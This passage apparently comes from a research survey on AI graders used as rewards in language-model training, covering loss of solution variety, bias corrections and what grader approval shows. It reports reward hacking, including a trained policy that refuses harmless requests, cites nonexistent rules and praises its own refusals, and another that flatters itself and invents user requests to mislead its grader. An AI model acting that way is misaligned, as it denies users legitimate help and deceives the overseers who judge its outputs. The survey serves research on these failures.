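1. x² − 6x + 11 = (x − 3)² + 2 ≥ 2, with equality at x = 3.
2. Half of 6 is 3, and 3² is 9, so write 11 as 9 + 2. The first three terms now form a perfect square, which can't be negative. The minimum is 2.
3. We claim that the minimum is 2. Subtracting 2 leaves (x − 3)(x − 3), and no real number times itself is below zero.
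4. Add and subtract 9 to get (x² − 6x + 9) − 9 + 11. The bracket is (x − 3)², so the smallest value is −9 + 11 = 2.
5. Step 1: complete the square. Step 2: the squared term vanishes at x = 3. Answer: 2.

All five solutions complete the square. A different approach is to set the derivative, 2x − 6, to zero. Another is to use the fact that the graph has the same height, 11, at x = 0 and x = 6, so its lowest point is halfway between them.

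*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in mathematical tools, problem setup or viewpoint. The researchers collected two human labels for each of 80 pairs of solutions, and the two labels agreed 80% of the time. Standard automatic measures did poorly against these labels. Under both shared word pairs and embeddings, light rewording was enough to make two solutions with the same approach look less similar than two solutions with different approaches.

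This matters for claims that a training method preserves variety. *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) added a bonus for less predictable word choice in correct solutions. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 64.4%, compared with 62.2% after ordinary training, and the solutions were more varied by counts of distinct equations and word sequences. The five solutions above would also be varied by those counts. Lee and colleagues found that 80.6% of the gain in textual variety during training with DIVER, a method that rewards differences in text, came from solutions that shared an approach.

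Varied approaches can improve accuracy. In one of Lee's tests, a small Qwen model wrote 16 solutions per problem, and the most common answer was taken as final. That answer was correct 58.1% of the time when all 16 solutions followed one approach and 64.9% when they covered four.

### Rewarding variety of approach

Lee and colleagues then tried to reward variety of approach directly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH training set for 100 steps, with eight rollouts per problem. A correct final answer earned the main reward. An AI grader, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, sorted the correct rollouts for each problem into groups by approach, and each correct rollout earned a larger bonus the smaller its group was.

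The researchers tried three formulas for a group of n solutions:

- Square root: 1/√n
- Square root with a prior: √(3/(n + 2)), which softens the penalty for large groups
- Linear: 1/n

If six of eight correct solutions use algebra and two use geometry, the square-root bonus is 0.41 for each algebraic solution and 0.71 for each geometric one. The policy can therefore gain by using the rarer approach. It can also gain from a grading error. Suppose all eight solutions complete the square, but the grader mistakes unusual notation in one of them for a new method. That solution earns a bonus of 1 and the others earn 0.38. Since all eight are correct, this gap is the only difference in reward, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would turn it into the maximum advantage of 2.65.

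Cov@16, the study's measure of variety, is the expected number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions to one problem. A grader sorts up to 64 correct solutions by approach. With M correct solutions, nᵢ of them in group i, the formula is

Cov@16 = Σᵢ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, 16) / C(M, 16)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each term is the probability that a random 16 include at least one solution from that group. If 56 of 64 solutions use algebra, 6 use geometry and 2 use calculus, the terms are 1, 0.84 and 0.44, and Cov@16 is 2.28.

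Lee and colleagues measured Cov@16 on 150 problems that allow at least three approaches. They used both the Qwen grader from training and GPT-5.2, which never supplied a reward. GPT-5.2 agreed with the final labels on 85% of the 80 human-labelled pairs. The accuracy figures come from OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems.

| Policy | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in 32 | Cov@16, GPT (held out) | Cov@16, Qwen (used in training) |
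|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.19% | 60.30% | 2.302 | 2.031 |
| GRPO, correct answers only | 27.81% | 64.44% | 1.786 | 1.702 |
| With square-root bonus | 29.71% | 65.04% | 1.426 | 1.657 |
| With square-root bonus and prior | 29.43% | 64.30% | 1.499 | 1.786 |
| With linear bonus | 29.53% | 66.22% | 1.492 | 1.708 |

By GPT's count, all three policies trained with the bonus used fewer approaches than the policy trained on correct answers alone, which already used fewer than the starting model. GPT counted more approaches than Qwen in the starting model and the correctness-only policy, but Qwen counted more than GPT in every policy trained with Qwen's scores. In the square-root run, variety fell by 18% according to Qwen and by 38% according to GPT.

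Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to write solutions that only the training grader counts as distinct. The reversal supports this, but the gaming can't have been very successful. Qwen's own count in the square-root run, 1.657, was slightly below its count for the policy that never received a bonus, and only the version with a prior had a clearly higher count. The study doesn't identify which features caused Qwen's errors. Earlier versions of the grading prompt had separated solutions because of differences in notation, formatting and extra checks, so these are the most likely causes.

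The evidence that the bonus failed to raise variety is stronger than the evidence for how much it reduced it. Three repeated runs of correctness-only GRPO averaged a Cov@16 of 1.707, with a standard deviation of 0.091. The bonus runs were 0.21 to 0.28 below that average, but the study reports no repeated runs for them. The count also depends on the held-out grader. For a policy trained with DIVER's textual bonus, GPT counted 1.519 approaches and Claude Sonnet 5 counted 1.756, a difference about as large as the effect of the bonus. Lee and colleagues say that their conclusions hold with either grader, but they list no Claude counts for the policies trained on Qwen's scores.

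### Narrowing without a biased grader

The correctness-only policy in the table also lost variety, from 2.302 to 1.786, although its reward depended only on the final answer. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can happen, using a simplified policy that chooses between several equally good strategies and one bad one. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, training with either GRPO or REINFORCE, an older and simpler method, eventually makes the policy use a single strategy with probability 1.

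Variety can start to shrink because of chance differences in sampling. Suppose a policy solves a problem by algebra 40% of the time and by geometry 40% of the time, and fails otherwise. By chance, a group of eight contains five algebraic solutions, two geometric ones and one failure. GRPO gives every correct solution the same advantage, 0.38, but applies it to five algebraic solutions and only two geometric ones. The update therefore raises the probability of algebra more, so the next group will probably contain more algebra, which then receives even more reinforcement. One method takes over even though grading against the answer key rewards both equally.

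Dang and colleagues prove a milder result for REINFORCE with the penalty. The good strategies keep the proportions they had in the starting model, so variety among them survives but can't grow. The reweighting formula predicts the same, because two solutions with equal rewards get the same factor, exp(R/β).

In practice, the penalty may be too weak to keep the proportions fixed. If a policy drops one of two equally common methods, its KL from the starting model is log 2, or about 0.69. With a β of 0.001, the value in Lee's experiments, this lowers the reward by only 0.0007. The reduction is small because the usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over what the trained policy still writes. Forward KL averages over what the starting model wrote, so it grows without limit as a method disappears. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *The Choice of Divergence* that training with reverse KL left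 a policy with a single solution style, while forward KL kept several. Models trained with reverse KL, or with no penalty, also solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers, and tracked how many different answers each model gave to its training problems. The untrained models, sampled equally often, gave more different answers and eventually solved more of the problems. Training also reduced the number of different answers to problems that the model had not yet solved. GRPO makes no update when every answer in a group is wrong, so this loss of variety must have spread from solved problems through the shared weights. However, the number of different final answers is weak evidence about the variety of methods,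 because when a problem has one correct answer, most of the different answers are mistakes.

Most of the variety is sometimes lost before reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used embeddings of final answers to measure variety in successive versions of Olmo 3, an open family of 7-billion-parameter models. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the original variety on average. In another branch, the developers first used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate reasoning by two other models, and this stage alone removed 62%. But the effect of reinforcement learning varied widely between tasks. In a branch of general assistants, it removed 37% of the original variety on GSM8K. The 93% figure doesn't contradict Lee's result, because embeddings can miss a change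 of approach.

Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83.4% of the loss remained on IFEval but only 38% on MBPP, a set of programming tasks. A policy that stops making varied errors has improved, so a fair test compares only correct solutions, as Cov@16 does.

Training a model to imitate examples can narrow its reasoning before any grader scores it. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on worked solutions to school mathematics problems and found that it increasingly concentrated on a single reasoning trace per question. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on board games often lost more variety than was necessary for their gain in accuracy. They lost less when the training data gave several optimal moves for each position.

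### Evidence that would implicate the grader

The paired runs suggested for hedging, one with the AI grader and one with an answer key, can also separate these causes if both use the same algorithm and penalty. If the AI-graded policy consistently loses more variety among its correct solutions, the grader caused the extra loss. The comparison needs several random seeds because which strategy survives depends heavily on luck.

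Which strategy survives is also evidence of what caused the narrowing. By chance alone, training tends to settle on strategies that were already common. In the path-counting problem, a policy that used the swapping method in 80% of its correct solutions before training could easily end up using nothing else, whatever the grader preferred. If it had used that method in only 20% of them and still switched to it in every run, a marking scheme that gives points for swapping would be a likely cause. Researchers would also have to rule out that the swapping method succeeds more often.

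Lee's experiment comes closest to the comparison standard because it includes a correctness-only run with the same starting model. The policies trained on Qwen's scores used fewer approaches by the held-out count. But the experiment had no repeated runs and no grader with a known bias, so it shows more about this reward's failure than about any particular grader preference. Its grader also scored variety, so the experiment can't show what happens when a grader scores the quality of reasoning and prefers one style.

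In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the policy gave the same faultless sentence for every problem. This is an extreme case of homogenization across prompts in the direction the grader favoured. But the policy had stopped reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that one that still solves problems would settle on a single method.

Kim and Choi's policies also narrowed in the direction their graders rewarded, but those graders rewarded only familiarity, rather than giving a quality score biased toward familiarity. The experiments by Song, Dang and Li rewarded correct answers, so they measure the narrowing that happens without an AI grader of reasoning. The comparisons of metaphors and other open-ended text used finished models and did not control for how each was trained.

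Nobody seems to have compared how many approaches models use when they are trained with an AI grader that scores the quality of reasoning and when they are trained on an answer key. The claim that these graders push models towards textbook approaches is therefore still a prediction from how the graders behave. Counting the approaches would be cheap, since Lee and colleagues paid about $7 per policy to have GPT-5.2 sort the solutions to all 150 problems.

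## Whether better graders and bias corrections fix the problem

A developer who suspects that a grader is shaping a policy's style can switch to a better grader or correct the bias of the current one. Both remedies can look good on a test set but do less well once a policy trains on the new reward, because training reinforces whatever that reward still gets wrong. The stronger rubric grader in the Scale AI study was an early example. It gave far less undeserved credit than the weak one, but the policy trained with it still wrote padded answers.

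### Graders that reason before scoring

One way to improve a grader is to let it reason before it gives a score. In tests by Jayarao and colleagues, this made a small Qwen grader more consistent. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether such graders also give better rewards.

They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the reference grader, so its scores from 0 to 9 defined quality throughout the study. It scored about 164,000 answers written by a mix of models, and the researchers used these scores to fine-tune smaller graders from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning graders learned to output the score directly. The reasoning graders learned to imitate the reference grader's written reasoning as well as its score, and then went through a round of GRPO with the reward

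1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where ŝ is the grader's score and s is the reference score. A score that was off by 3 points earned 0.89. In practice this round mostly fixed formatting, cutting the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to below 1%.

The graders then trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for up to 1,200 steps on general instructions. GRPO compared eight rollouts per prompt, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The reward was the grader's expected score, so an answer with a 60% probability of a 7 and a 40% probability of an 8 earned 7.4. The reference grader scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts throughout training.

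Every policy trained with a non-reasoning grader had its reference grader scores fall before the end of training, although most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own grader. Larger non-reasoning graders delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

With reasoning graders of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies again received nearly the maximum score from their own graders, but this time the reference grader's scores also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Judged by these scores alone, the training appears successful.

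The best-scoring policy, a Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader, learned to refuse harmless requests, cite nonexistent rules as justification, and praise its own refusals as correct. All 100 outputs that the researchers inspected followed this strategy. In the published example, the reference grader treated the invented rule as real in its reasoning and gave the refusal a 9. The grading prompt already contained a rule against manipulative answers because preliminary runs had produced some. Rewriting the prompt further to target this pattern didn't help.

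The same outputs also scored well on creative writing with a grader that had no part in the experiment. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing prompts, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%), but only 39.1% on a set of hard prompts. The two Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark, so the Llama policy is closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

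A smaller experiment with graders that compare two answers had the same result. The grader that reasoned chose the same winner as the reference grader 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the one that didn't. A Llama policy trained with the reasoning grader scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and 86.8%. But the policy had also learned to mislead the grader by praising itself and by pretending the user had asked for extra things that its answer provided.

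Refusing and boasting are very different from a style of reasoning, but the boasting builds on a preference that Xu and colleagues measured in ordinary graders. In their test, a closing note that the response had been carefully revised was enough to raise its score.

### Why agreement did not predict the outcome

Before training any policy, Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely each grader agreed with the reference grader on 738 held-out answers. Alpha is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance. The table compares these scores with what later happened to the policies.

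| Grader | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference grader |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after a peak |
| 14B, no reasoning, given a rubric | 89.7 | Fell after a peak |
| 4B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 85.1 | Never became high |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Never became high |
| 8B, short reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | Fell |
| 8B, medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below long reasoning on average |
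| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to the end |
| 8B, long reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Rose to the end |

The 14-billion-parameter grader with a rubric from the reference grader had the highest agreement, but the policies it trained lost quality. The 4-billion-parameter grader with long reasoning had slightly lower agreement than the plain 14-billion-parameter grader, yet its policies kept improving.

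Part of the reason is that the 738 test answers came from other models, and a policy in training soon writes things those models rarely wrote. Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers have some odd feature, and the grader overrates these answers by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that rate, only about seven of the test answers would have the feature, so the agreement score would hardly change. But with a β of 0.02, the reweighting formula multiplies the odds of such answers by e⁵, or about 148, which raises their share from 1% to 60%. These runs used no penalty, so the share could keep growing.

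This explains why high agreement gave no protection, but not why the reasoning graders' policies scored so well with the reference grader. The imitation stage may be the reason. Reasoning graders trained without it agreed with the reference grader almost as often, but their policies scored well only with the graders that trained them. Graders that had copied the reference grader's reasoning may also have copied its weaknesses, including a tendency to accept invented rules. A policy that learned to exploit such a weakness in its own grader would then have exploited it in the reference grader too.

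Liu and colleagues conclude, more favourably, that supervising the grader's reasoning step by step is valuable. Both explanations may be partly right. The scores can't distinguish between them, because the grader that defined quality was one of the graders being fooled. The transfer to GPT-4.1 shows that the weakness isn't unique to gpt-oss-120b, but OpenAI made both models, so a grader from another company might have been harder to mislead.

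### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Developers often correct a reward by subtracting a penalty for a known bias, usually length. The policy may then shift towards another surface feature that still raises the reward, which Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution. Some fixes for step rewards had a similar result. The minimum rule removed most of the incentive to split steps, but policies trained on it alone eventually wrote empty or merely polite replies.

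The experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, described earlier for its effect on length, was a direct test. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a public reward model, and the researchers subtracted

λ · (number of tokens) / 100

from its score, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At the strongest setting, 50 extra tokens cost 4 points. Each setting had four runs of 600 steps. The researchers then asked each policy 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was right. They also gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

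| Measure | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. It also made the policy slightly more confident and much less accurate on the trivia questions, while MMLU accuracy barely moved. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the correction a success. In the runs without a penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so training with the reward model alone didn't cause those changes. Confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. How often the policy abandoned its answers when the user pushed back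 did not change significantly.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty and the reward model both encourage models to drop hedges, because hedges take up tokens and reward models tend to score hedged text lower.

The penalty mainly hurt accuracy, though. The gap between stated confidence and trivia accuracy grew from 24 points without a penalty to 43 with the strongest one. Of those 19 extra points, 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain. With λ at 8, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52. With λ at 4, the interval overlaps the one for no penalty, so the harm is clear only at the strongest setting.

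Overcorrection could also explain part of the result. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the same reward model and found that on mathematics questions it already gave correct answers lower scores when they were wordy. Training without a length penalty added only 12 tokens to answers, so there was little length bias to remove, and the strongest penalty pushed answers well below their original length. The authors classify the outcome as substitution because confidence also changed.

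The experiment used a learned reward model, a limit of 256 tokens per answer, and confidence stated as a number, so it doesn't show how a length penalty on a prompted grader would affect hedges or self-corrections in a long reasoning trace.

### What tests on fixed texts can't detect

Developers usually check a bias correction on a fixed set of texts, measuring whether the corrected reward still depends on length and still ranks good answers above bad ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can reliably show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere.

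Their proof uses a simple model in which every text has a length, a confidence and a quality. In each starting model, the three properties have an average of 0 and the same spread. The reward model adds them together, although only quality matters, and the correction subtracts length. The properties are unrelated in the test texts but may be correlated in the starting models. The proof compares four starting models that differ only in these correlations. The table shows how the correction changes the trained policy in each case when β is 1.

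| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better quality, but confidence also moved |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the last row, for example, the starting model's longer answers tend to be better, so the length bonus also raised quality, and removing it lowers quality. In the first row, longer answers tend to be worse, so the same correction improves quality.

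All four rows use the same test texts, reward model and corrected reward model, so any test based on them gives the same result in every row. This includes tests of ranking accuracy, win rates and correlations with length, even if the tester knows the true quality of every text. Adding more kinds of text to the fixed set doesn't solve the problem, because the outcome depends on the model that will be trained.

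A second theorem shows that developers can always tell the outcomes apart if they train one policy with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, then measure quality and the other surface features in each policy's own texts. This is close to true by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes. In practice, features that nobody measures can still change, and someone has to know the true quality of the answers, information developers often lack when they turn to an AI grader.

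The definition of substitution is also broad, counting any shift in an untargeted surface feature, even a welcome one, when quality fails to improve. In the table's substitution row, confidence falls because removing the pressure on length also removes an indirect pressure on confidence.

If the fixed texts come from the starting model and β is known, weighted averages over those texts can sometimes estimate the changes from training without a training run. The reweighting formula gives the weight that each text would have after training, exp(R/β). The estimate fails when the trained policy writes texts that the starting model almost never wrote, such as the Llama policy's refusals with invented rules.

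The impossibility result shows that fixed tests can fail, not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimized a policy against each. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the outcome when the policy picked the highest-scoring of several answers, and 0.61 after training with PPO. Accuracy on a fixed test set therefore helps predict the outcome, but imperfectly. In a 2024 comparison of four reward models by Ivison and colleagues, the one with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, trained the weakest policy, and one that scored 73.6 trained the strongest. This is weaker evidence because the policies' averages differed by only 1.2 points and came from single runs.

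### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published corrections for biases in preference training. Five showed a loss of true quality in at least one setting, two of them only when Lamparth's team retested them. The papers on another twelve measured the optimized policy's texts and reported a gain, but not what happened to the other surface features. The papers on the remaining thirteen didn't measure the policy's quality. No work in the survey tracked confidence in the policy's own texts.

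The survey found no correction that had been shown to remove a bias without moving it elsewhere. Many of the corrections may have done so, but the evidence needed to tell is missing.

A correction can weaken the correlation between reward and length across a dataset but strengthen it among answers to the same prompt. In one of the new tests, Lamparth and colleagues applied a method from a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues to five reward models. The method fits a smooth curve of reward against length over a whole dataset and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. That average was calculated across answers to different prompts, but training and answer selection compare answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four of the newer reward models gave higher rewards to shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them this bias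 was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. On GSM8K, all five models gave higher rewards to longer answers after the correction, and the correlation was stronger than before for the four newer ones. For one of the five, the accuracy of the selected answers fell by 3.6 points.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any proposed correction on at least two starting models of different origin, either with a short training run or by best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They also recommend reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with the change in quality. These tests take little compute compared with a full training run, but someone still has to choose which features to measure.

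### Removing a bias inside the reward model

A length penalty works on the reward after the model has computed it. Fein and colleagues corrected the computation itself, using a method related to the steering experiments by Xu and colleagues. They collected the reward model's hidden states for pairs of texts that differ in one feature, such as "The answer is 12" with and without an expression of doubt in front. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p for that feature. The correction then removes the part of any hidden state h that lies along it:

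h′ = h − α · (p · h) · p

When α is 1, the hidden state has no component left along p. For example, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4), and the reward no longer depends on the first number.

The uncorrected results cover five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. To test the effect of length, the team compared incorrect answers to school mathematics problems with two versions of the correct answers, a normal one of about 170 words and a wordy one of about 480. An older model, based on DeBERTa, picked the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several of the newer models picked it less often when it was wordy, sometimes choosing a concise wrong answer instead.

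Removing the directions reduced both biases. The hedging result is encouraging for separating fair penalties from unfair ones. After the correction, each reward model still preferred direct answers on questions where it could identify the right answer, but it now preferred hedged answers where it couldn't.

The effect of the correction depends heavily on its strength, α. In another test, Fein and colleagues attached a low, medium or high confidence label to each answer and measured how well the label the reward model preferred tracked correctness. For Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rank correlation rose from 0.18 without correction to 0.39 with α at 1, then dropped to 0.01 with α at 1.5. For the Llama version, which was also used in the substitution experiment, the correlation was 0.35 both without correction and with α at 0.5, and fell to 0.13 with α at 1. It fell apparently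 because the direction carried information about correctness in that model, and the correction removed all of it.

The corrections had little effect on general ability. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broad benchmark for reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction and didn't change after the hedging correction. In best-of-64 selection, the length correction reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 and improved the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval for four of the five reward models. On GSM8K, the average accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. These gains are small, but they occurred in the setting where the curve-fitting method went wrong.

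Two biases were hard to remove. On questions they could otherwise get right, the reward models sided with a user who suggested a wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement reduced this but had side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. The reward models also scored text higher or lower according to how typical it was of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. Fein and colleagues regard this signal as too entangled with content to remove with a single direction, which would make a preference for familiar text hard to subtract.

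Fein and colleagues used the corrected reward models to pick the best of 64 answers, but didn't train policies with them. Picking among answers puts much less pressure on a reward than hundreds of training steps do, and it doesn't let the policy learn to write anything new. It's still an open question whether the corrections hold up in training.

### Training graders on altered pairs

Training on examples can also teach a grader to ignore a feature. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this for twelve biases, including length, authority, confident wording, sycophancy and position. Each training pair contains a good answer and a worse one with a feature that a biased grader would favor, such as an invented citation. They use reinforcement learning to train graders that write out a verdict. For reward models, they use contrastive learning, which pushes the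 scores of the two answers apart.

Zhou and colleagues measured the biases using answer pairs that people had already ranked, 500 for each bias. They added the feature being tested to the pairs, then used a strong model to filter out pairs in which the change had reversed which answer was better. A verdict counted as biased only if the grader had ranked the original pair correctly, so a grader that couldn't tell which answer was better wasn't scored as biased. The biases were common across eleven graders that write verdicts and seven reward models, but varied a lot between models. The training reduced them and, according to Zhou and colleagues, largely preserved the graders' general ability.

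If the feature always appears in the worse answer in pairs like these, a grader may learn that the feature itself is a bad sign. Something similar may have happened with length. The newer reward models marked down correct answers for being wordy, and Fein and colleagues point out that the developers of these models had curated their training data to remove a preference for long answers.

Counterfactual pairs, which change one property and hold the rest fixed, can avoid this if the feature is sometimes in the preferred answer and sometimes in the rejected one. Leng and colleagues fine-tuned their reward model on such pairs, so stated confidence still affected the score but had to match the answer's quality. Policies trained with this reward model were better calibrated. This is stronger evidence than most corrections have because it comes from trained policies, but the tests measured only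 confidence and accuracy.

Like this correction, the precision reward that Ryu and colleagues used against padding adds information about when a surface feature is justified, so a policy can still earn points for a long or confident answer if the content supports it. A flat length penalty subtracts as many points for a necessary caveat as for filler. That difference may explain why the two corrections held up in training and the penalty did not, though no experiment has compared them on the same model.

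### Using disagreement between graders

A trainer can have several graders score the same answer and lower the reward when they disagree. Suppose three graders add 0.04, 0.02 and 0 points for a long answer. The average bonus is 0.02, with a standard deviation of about 0.016. If the trainer subtracts the standard deviation from the average, the long answer keeps a bonus of only 0.004. But if all three graders add 0.02, the standard deviation is zero and the answer keeps the full bonus.

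The method therefore removes only the biases that graders don't share. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in the title of their 2024 study that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Fein and colleagues add that an ensemble can't target a specific feature for removal.

Combining graders helps more when they differ from one another. The Llama policy's refusals fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 as well as its own Qwen-based grader, so a trainer who combined those three would have seen little disagreement to act on. Graders that share a rubric may not differ much either, as the closely correlated rewards in the *DRT* experiments suggest. The Scale AI study is more hopeful, because its panel of three graders unanimously rejected much of the credit that the weak grader gave. A trainer who included that panel in the reward could have withheld this credit, but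 would have needed several expensive verdicts for every rollout. The panel would not have stopped the padding that the rubric itself rewarded.

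## What a grader's approval shows after training

An AI grader reads only a policy's write-up, the text describing how it reached its answer, and has to infer from it the method the policy used. When a policy's score from the grader rises during training, developers tend to conclude that the policy now reasons better. They are right if the higher score came from better methods, but not if it came only from write-ups the grader prefers.

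### Two proofs and a guess

Suppose the task is to add up the first 100 odd numbers. These three responses all give the correct answer:

| Response | Text |
|---|---|
| Hedged proof | An odd number 2k − 1 might be k² − (k − 1)², if I have that right. Then most terms should cancel, which probably leaves 100² = 10,000. |
| Polished proof | Each odd number 2k − 1 equals k² − (k − 1)². Adding these from k = 1 to k = 100 cancels everything except 100², so the sum is 10,000. |
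| Polished guess | The first one, two, three and four odd numbers add up to 1, 4, 9 and 16. These are the square numbers, so the first 100 add up to 100² = 10,000. |

The two proofs use the same method and differ only in wording. The polished proof and the polished guess read equally well, but the guess extends a pattern from four cases without showing that it continues. The pattern happens to continue here, but the same approach fails on another well-known problem. Connecting one to five points on a circle with straight lines divides the disc into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Doubling again suggests 32 for six points, but the maximum is 31.

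A grader that judged only methods would give equal scores to a hedged proof and a polished proof that used the same method, and a lower score to a polished guess. A grader that responds to wording might score the polished guess above the hedged proof. A policy trained with that grader could raise its score by polishing its proofs, which is harmless, or by replacing them with confident guesses, and the score alone wouldn't show which had happened.

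A model could also guess 10,000 from the pattern and then write the polished proof to justify it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) warns that written reasoning doesn't always represent the computation behind an answer, and recommends that researchers test whether it does before treating it as evidence.

### Why approval becomes weaker evidence

The argument has four premises:

1. An AI grader's approval stands in for people's endorsement of the method, meaning the judgment they would reach after checking it.
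2. Before training, approval and endorsement usually go together.
3. Training makes whatever raises approval more common.
4. Surface features raise approval even when the method is poor.

If all four hold, approval is weaker evidence of a sound method after training than it was before.

The claim about endorsement describes why developers use graders for reasoning. A developer who only wants text that users like at first sight can ignore the argument. The link between approval and endorsement before training is well supported for strong graders. One such grader's scores for competition proofs were, on average, within about a point of the experts' scores. The reweighting formula implies that training favours whatever raises approval, because it treats a point for style like a point for correctness. Whether the claim about surface features holds depends on the grader and the feature. For example,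 invented citations can mislead even a strong grader that confident wording hardly affects.

Suppose half of a policy's solutions use a sound method, and the grader approves 90% of those and 20% of the rest. About 82% of approved solutions are then sound. Now suppose training polishes all the write-ups without changing the mix of methods, and the grader approves 95% of the sound solutions and 70% of the rest. Only about 58% of approved solutions are now sound.

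Training may also improve the policy's methods. If 80% of the solutions are now sound, an approved one is sound 84% of the time, slightly more often than before training. But a developer who ignored the grader would already expect 80%, so approval adds only four points and is less informative about any particular solution than it was before training.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two approval rates, which fell from 4.5 to about 1.4 in this example. If polish had raised approval of sound methods from 90% to 95% and of poor methods from 20% to 21%, the ratio would have stayed at about 4.5. The argument therefore holds only if surface features raise approval of poor methods proportionally more than approval of sound ones. That seems likely when a grader already approves most sound solutions, because their approval rate has little room to rise.

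The Scale AI study came closest to measuring whether a grader's approval becomes weaker evidence as training goes on. The reference panel rejected a growing share of the new credit given by the weak grader, but not of that given by the strong grader. The panel consisted of AI models, so this result doesn't directly measure human endorsement, but it suggests that approval can lose much of its value as evidence with one grader, while the loss is hard to detect with another.

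### Objections

Training pressure on presentation can also change the content of a model's answers. In the Scale AI study, medical answers became less factually correct, and in another experiment a length penalty lowered accuracy on trivia questions. A change in presentation alone, as when a hedged proof becomes a polished one, seems harmless, but good presentation can hide a poor method from the grader.

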